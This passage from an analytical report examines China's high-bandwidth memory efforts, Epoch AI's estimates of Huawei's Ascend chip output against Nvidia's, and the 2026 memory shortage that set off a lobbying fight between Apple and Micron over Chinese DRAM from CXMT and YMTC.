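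| Filling the holes with metal | Yes |
| Grinding the wafers thin | Limited |
| Exposing the ends of the copper | Yes, for precise high-volume tools |
| Cutting out the dies | No |
| Aligning and bonding the layers | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | No |

The controls mostly affect the early steps, where CXMT appears to lose the most chips. Chinese packaging companies can buy bonding machines freely, but they still need experience to stack twelve fragile dies without cracking or warping them.

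### Huawei's stockpile

Chinese buyers prepared for the rule by stocking up on HBM. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, mostly Samsung's HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside processor dies made by TSMC of Taiwan.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had used most of its stockpiled high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2025. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. Each 910C chip needs eight stacks, and the older 910B needs four. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had used the stock to make 610,000 of the newer chip and 300,000 of the older one. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, that took about 7.6 million stacks and left enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory probably raised that number to 430,000.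 Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

The smuggling figure is much less reliable than the other figures. Epoch AI derived it from unusual rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative. Two people told Reuters in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

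### CXMT's progress

Most public information about CXMT's HBM comes from unnamed sources and analysts' models. CXMT has not confirmed the reports, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in its share prospectus.

In 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources said that CXMT was sending HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned volume production for 2026. That plan reportedly slipped. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 steadily and was having more trouble with twelve layers. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and move to HBM3E, a faster version, because customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

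On 31 August The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two unnamed people said that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, according to the Korean business site The Investor. If the tests went well, the two companies could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production. People familiar with CXMT estimated that the company was three to five years behind the leading makers.

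In late October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, which suggests that the output reported in August was mainly samples. One also said that in tests the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and a version modified to raise the yield.

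The yield in the Reuters report is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled four months earlier, although their figure was for HBM3. The similarity makes low yields more credible, but neither figure comes from CXMT.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much usable data as a wafer CXMT devotes to HBM, and ordinary DRAM earned a higher margin in 2026. Wang and colleagues estimated that HBM took about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers CXMT could process each month at the end of 2025. They expected HBM to take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they thought the government would press CXMT to put China's AI industry ahead of its own profits.

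Chinese AI chip designers have little choice but to accept expensive, inferior domestic memory. Reuters reported that CXMT's HBM3E would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two others had raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

### Huawei's own memory and the role of YMTC

Huawei describes the memory in its Ascend 950 series as its own HBM and has not named the manufacturer. The series has two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 gigabytes of HiZQ 2.0 memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

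Epoch AI thinks the memory in Huawei's 950PR is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, than to conventional HBM, because the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and, in a purported photograph, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities, though the memory could also be a custom CXMT design. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, where low bandwidth matters less, and appears to be saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

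The 950DT needs at least HBM3-class memory. Huawei's documentation shows four stacks, so each has to supply about 1 terabyte a second, somewhat more than standard HBM3. Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version with the same bandwidth. A defective stack would not explain this version, because a full chip with one dead stack would have 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that it uses eight-layer stacks instead of the full version's twelve-layer ones, which would suit what CXMT can make. This is consistent with CXMT being the supplier but does not prove it.

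YMTC's subsidiary XMC is the other likely source of HBM for Huawei. Epoch AI's model treats XMC as selling all its HBM to Huawei and assumes it makes a tenth as much as CXMT, a figure no company has reported. YMTC has years of experience with hybrid bonding from making flash chips. Future HBM could use hybrid bonding instead of solder bumps, but a maker would have to bond many thin dies, while YMTC now bonds two wafers.

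### How much the shortage limits Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the supply of HBM is the main limit. It calculated how much HBM Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would support. For the 950PR, which does not seem to need HBM, it used a press report of Huawei's shipping plans.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
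|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR or a similar DRAM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI compared the two companies by converting their chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, based on peak arithmetic speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Chips with foreign HBM make up more than two-fifths of Huawei's total in H100s, so the 3.8% figure overstates what China could sustain alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM.

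Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM uses the SemiAnalysis forecast of CXMT's wafers, so it isn't independent evidence of CXMT's growth. Epoch AI adds a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a processor, and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Its figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic, since in late October CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production. But removing those chips would lower Huawei's share only to about 3.3%.

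Peak arithmetic speed is also an imperfect measure. It rates the 950PR and 950DT equally, although the 950PR would be much slower at generating text, and it leaves out software, where Nvidia is well ahead. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. If Huawei runs short of processor dies or packaging capacity before HBM, Epoch AI's figures through 2028 are too high.

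There is still strong evidence that HBM is the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2026. Huawei designed half of its planned output around slower memory, and its competitors are willing to buy from a supplier that discards most of the chips it makes.

CXMT could greatly narrow the gap in memory and still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to about nine. Together, these ratios give Nvidia nearly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese makers would use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, but Huawei would still produce only 12%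 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### How far ahead Micron is

Micron had 18% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK Hynix with 50% and Samsung with 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. Most of that revenue came from HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to produce.

Micron has also been shipping HBM4 in volume since early 2026. HBM4 doubles the number of data lines to 2,048. Even at the standard speed of 8 gigabits a second per line, a stack carries about 2 terabytes a second, two and a half times as much as HBM3. CXMT's HBM3E is nominally one generation behind HBM4, but if it performs like HBM3, the gap is closer to two generations. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. The two-year gap between that date and CXMT's first production understates CXMT's lag, because CXMT still has to raise its yield and output.

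Micron and CXMT do not yet compete for the same customers in high-bandwidth memory. American law bars Micron from selling to Huawei, and Nvidia has no reason to buy CXMT's memory, which is slower and more expensive.

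## The memory shortage and Micron's campaign against Chinese chips, 2025 to 2026

AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made ordinary DRAM scarce in 2025 and 2026, and the shortage gave CXMT and YMTC a chance to sell to large American companies. By the summer of 2026, Apple was lobbying the Trump administration to accept its use of Chinese memory, while Micron, one of Apple's suppliers, was lobbying to stop it.

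### How AI demand caused the shortage

Data-centre operators buy memory in huge quantities and can outbid most other customers. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix therefore moved production towards HBM and made less of the DRAM that goes into phones, computers and cars, as the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies) explains in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Because HBM takes up far more of a wafer for each gigabyte, the switch reduced the total amount of memory they could make, and they could not build new plants quickly enough to make up the difference.

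DRAM prices rose by more than 50% in a single quarter of 2026, and by August they were roughly four times as high as in the previous autumn, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026). At the start of the year, Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15 to 20%. In late June, Apple raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads and blamed "unsustainable" memory costs, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026).

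For years, Apple's orders kept the memory makers' plants busy, and Apple used them to force prices down. The shortage took away that bargaining power. *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* (2026) describes ill feeling between Apple and Micron. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, previously ran Sandisk, another Apple supplier, and reportedly disliked Apple so much that he rarely met with the company.

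Micron lost $5.8 billion in the slump of fiscal 2023, but by July 2026 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its goods, had passed 80%.

### What the Chinese makers gained

The shortage let CXMT charge more for the chips it already made, and buyers who had avoided the company began to approach it. CXMT listed its shares in July 2026 and by August was China's largest chipmaker by market value, according to *Apple tests Chinese memory chips for iPhone and MacBook* (2026). By the end of 2025, its monthly capacity was 13 times its output in December 2019.

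Counterpoint Research put CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. It put YMTC's share of flash memory at 14%, up from 9%.

The established makers had left part of the market open. The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer* (2026) notes that they were making fewer of the basic chips used in televisions and phones. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, warns that other industries have handed low-margin, high-volume work to Chinese companies in the same way, and that those companies then used the experience to move into more advanced products. It expects YMTC and CXMT to keep gaining ground unless governments act.

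By August, HP and Acer were already using CXMT's DRAM in laptops for sale outside the United States. CXMT and YMTC attracted buyers mainly because they had chips to sell. Their memory was not especially cheap, since they had raised their prices too.

### What American law allows

American restrictions on the two companies differ, and none of them stops a private company from buying a standard chip.

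| Restriction | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List: exports to the company need a licence | Since December 2022 | Not listed |
| Chinese military companies list | Since January 2024 | Since January 2025 |
| Section 5949: federal agencies may not buy electronics containing its chips | From December 2027 | From December 2027 |
| Private purchases of its standard chips | Legal | Legal |

Section 5949 is part of the defence act for fiscal 2023, and Congress gave agencies and suppliers five years to prepare for it. It does not apply to sales to households or businesses, but it will affect them because computer makers often sell the same models to government offices and families. They would have to make separate versions or track which machines contain Chinese memory. Zuhair, in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, expects this to discourage manufacturers from using the chips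 at all. Manufacturers can mostly avoid the problem by using the chips only in products for foreign markets, as HP and Acer did.

The Pentagon draws up the Chinese military companies list under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. A listing restricts defence contracts and damages a company's reputation. The list grew from 134 companies in January 2025 to 188 in June 2026, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

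In February 2026 the Pentagon published an update to its list of Chinese military companies that removed YMTC and CXMT and added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, but it withdrew the update the same day. S&P Global (2026) said that removing the two memory makers could make it easier for American manufacturers to buy Chinese memory, and reported that HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were considering their first purchases. The next update, in June, kept both memory makers on the list.

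### CXMT's suit against the Pentagon

CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August in the federal court in Washington, asking it to overturn the company's listing as a Chinese military company. CXMT says it makes DRAM for civilian and commercial use and has no affiliation with the Chinese military. It says the decision was arbitrary, lacked evidence and violated its right to due process, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). CXMT had spent more than a year giving officials information in the hope of being removed from the list.

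CXMT also argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. Most DRAM does, but that may not settle the case. The law covers companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, as well as companies the army owns or controls. In the *South China Morning Post*'s *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said the suit would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough. This question matters more to CXMT than whether soldiers use its chips, because it has substantial state investors.

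CXMT's better argument is that the Pentagon never adequately explained why it reversed, within a day, its decision to remove the company from its list. Courts usually let officials reverse national security decisions but expect them to give reasons. In August an appeals court partly overturned a ruling for the Pentagon over a drone maker's listing because the department had given no public rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

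Alibaba, which sued in June, won a preliminary injunction on 26 October against contract restrictions tied to its own listing, as Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The injunction is temporary and does not bind the judge in CXMT's case. Even a complete win for CXMT would leave section 5949 in force, because that law names the company directly.

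### Apple's request and the fight in Washington

In late June the *Financial Times* reported that Apple was seeking US government approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). Apple did not legally need approval. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Apple wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not put CXMT on the Entity List. A listing could leave Apple with a supplier unable to deliver.

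Reports soon said the plan also included YMTC, but they disagree about where Apple would sell the products containing the chips. *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026) says only in China, while the later account of Apple's dispute with Micron says anywhere outside the United States. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, appealed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, some of whom objected. Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM by 8 July, according to *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (Constantin, 2026).

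Members of Congress responded as they had in 2022 to Apple's plan to buy from YMTC. In a bipartisan letter of 14 July, they called on the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List. They also wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ban imports of Chinese memory and ask allies to do the same, according to Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*.

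Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Mehrotra and other Micron executives had been lobbying Lutnick and his colleagues against the plan. The executives objected to any sales by Chinese memory makers to American technology companies, wherever the finished devices were sold. They also offered to build American plants faster, according to The News International's *Micron presses Trump to block Apple's China chip plan* (2026).

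The administration had reasons to please both companies. President Trump wanted lower consumer prices and more American chipmaking, and was avoiding new restrictions on Chinese companies during trade talks. The administration had also held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, although officials had flagged them as security risks, according to a Reuters report cited by AppleMagazine.

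Lutnick publicly sided with Micron on 14 August. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he told the *Journal*, and said he had made this clear to Apple. Stanciuc points out that Lutnick had no rule to enforce this, because Apple would need a licence only to share product information with the Chinese makers. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that "there isn't a lot of customization" in memory, which suggests that Apple could buy standard parts and share very little.

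Buying DRAM from CXMT may be harder for Apple than Khan implied. Qualifying YMTC's flash chips in 2022 took painstaking engineering work, and if CXMT's DRAM needs similar work, some of the technical exchange could require a licence. Lutnick could also apply pressure in other ways, since his department can propose CXMT for the Entity List and Apple has needed the administration's goodwill on tariffs.

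Ten days later, Micron's shares fell after the technology site Wccftech reported that Trump would allow the purchases once China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited the United States in September. Evans (2026) noted in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that the story relied heavily on one social media post. No public record shows that the administration had approved or banned the purchases by early December 2026, or that Apple had signed a contract. Lutnick's statement of opposition therefore remains the clearest account of the administration's position.

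### Would Chinese memory help, and could it ruin Micron?

Apple argued to the government that Chinese chips would ease the shortage and could lower prices for American consumers. The short-run effect on prices would probably be small, because CXMT's output is limited and, in a shortage, other customers would have bought most of the chips it sold to Apple. An analyst cited in Sohail (2026), *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won’t Fix Supply*, thought a deal would not solve Apple's supply or pricing problems, and that Apple's real aim was to reduce the risk of running out. Prices would fall more if large, reliable orders encouraged CXMT to build more plants, but that would take years.

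Apple also accuses Micron of price gouging and cites its margins as evidence. High margins show that memory is scarce, but not that Micron caused the scarcity. Apple's more serious complaint is that Micron is reinvesting too slowly and will give AI customers too much of the new capacity.

Micron answers that it plans to spend $250 billion in the United States and that higher device prices have causes besides memory. Memory executives add that Apple and other customers pressed their suppliers so hard in past slumps that the suppliers cut back, which led to the current shortage. Both sides may be right. The spending plan shows that Micron is willing to build, but it does little to help companies that need DRAM in 2026, and Micron has good reason to sell the new output to whoever pays most.

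Micron warned officials that Chinese companies could destroy American memory making, as Chinese competition helped destroy American steelmaking. The comparison is fair in some respects, since steel also needs expensive plants and sells largely on price, which favours state-backed producers in a slump.

Micron's current profits protect it less from a fall in prices than they seem to. At a gross margin of 80%, goods that sell for $100 cost $20 to make. If prices fell by three-quarters, reversing the fourfold rise, the same goods would sell for $25 and the margin would drop to 20%, before Micron paid for research and other overheads. This assumes that all its prices moved together and its costs stayed the same.

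The steel comparison has other weaknesses. Export controls limit the tools CXMT can buy, whereas a steelmaker can buy a modern mill. Samsung and SK Hynix would still compete with Micron if CXMT disappeared. Apple's orders would strengthen CXMT but would not decide whether it survives, because it already has a large home market and state investors. If Apple refused to buy from CXMT, the overcapacity that Micron fears would remain.

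### The security case and the commercial case

Opponents of Chinese memory often argue both that it competes unfairly and that it threatens national security. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024) had already observed the two arguments blending in the American case against older types of Chinese chip. The distinction matters because a ban on security grounds would also protect Micron's prices.

Spying is the weakest security argument against the purchases, at least for American users, because Apple proposed to put the chips in devices sold abroad. Akhter, a data-centre lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, concedes that if spying is the only concern, a refusal looks more like protectionism. He still opposes the purchases because he thinks Apple's testing and orders would help a state-backed company become a global competitor, and that Beijing could later exploit the world's dependence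 on it.

Akhter cites Apple's history in China, where the company was investing $55 billion a year in its supply chain by 2015. In 2018 it moved Chinese users' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator, and in 2022 it limited a file-sharing feature that protesters had used. Akhter wants the government to refuse Apple any assurance and put CXMT on the Entity List. His examples show that Beijing can put pressure on a company that depends on China. They are weaker evidence of how much a limited purchase of DRAM would add to that dependence, since Apple already builds many of its devices there and could keep buying from Micron and the Korean makers.

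ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* weighs the same risks but recommends allowing Chinese memory in products for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk expects this to lower prices for American companies and consumers. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Williams (2026) of CSIS sees a conflict between companies' short-term need for DRAM and longer-term considerations.

Large orders from Apple could also either slow or help Chinese AI. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM and HBM from the same supply of wafers, so the orders would give it another reason to delay HBM for Huawei. But the profits could pay for new plants, some of which would later make HBM. The delay would come sooner, though the benefit from new plants could last longer.

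The case for limiting dependence is therefore reasonable, but a cap on the share of memory that an American company buys from China would address it and still let Apple buy some chips. Micron wants to keep Chinese makers out of American companies' supply chains altogether, even for phones that never enter the United States. The dependence argument alone does not justify such a broad exclusion, which closely matches Micron's commercial interest.

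### What Micron stands to gain and lose

Keeping Apple from buying Chinese memory would deprive Apple of bargaining power and CXMT of a valuable endorsement, as happened with YMTC in 2022. Both effects would help Micron even if Chinese memory posed no security risk. Micron's warnings may still be true, but officials have good reason to check them against sources with less at stake.

On 1 July the industry group SEMI, which represents Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix among others, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the shortage. *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026) reports that SEMI warned that attempts to manage prices or production would make matters worse. SEMI suggested tax deductions on consumer electronics instead, according to *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government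 intervention* (Morales, 2026). Weeks later, Micron's executives were reportedly asking the same administration to keep a competitor's chips away from Apple. SEMI speaks for many companies, so the letter is not Micron's own statement, but together the two positions would leave memory makers free to set prices while the government limited their competition.

Micron has worked to stay close to the Trump administration. Mehrotra travelled to China with Trump in 2026, and Lutnick attended several events celebrating progress at Micron's plants. The company has contributed to the new White House ballroom and pledged $250 million to match federal payments to children's savings accounts. Apple has courted Trump similarly, and Cook has been friendly with him since Trump's first term.

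The campaign carries risks for Micron too. Apple is one of the world's largest memory buyers and may hold the dispute against Micron when supply is plentiful again. Beijing could also retaliate, as it appeared to do in 2023 when it restricted Micron's sales. But Micron now depends much less on mainland China for revenue, so it has less to lose there than when it lobbied against YMTC.
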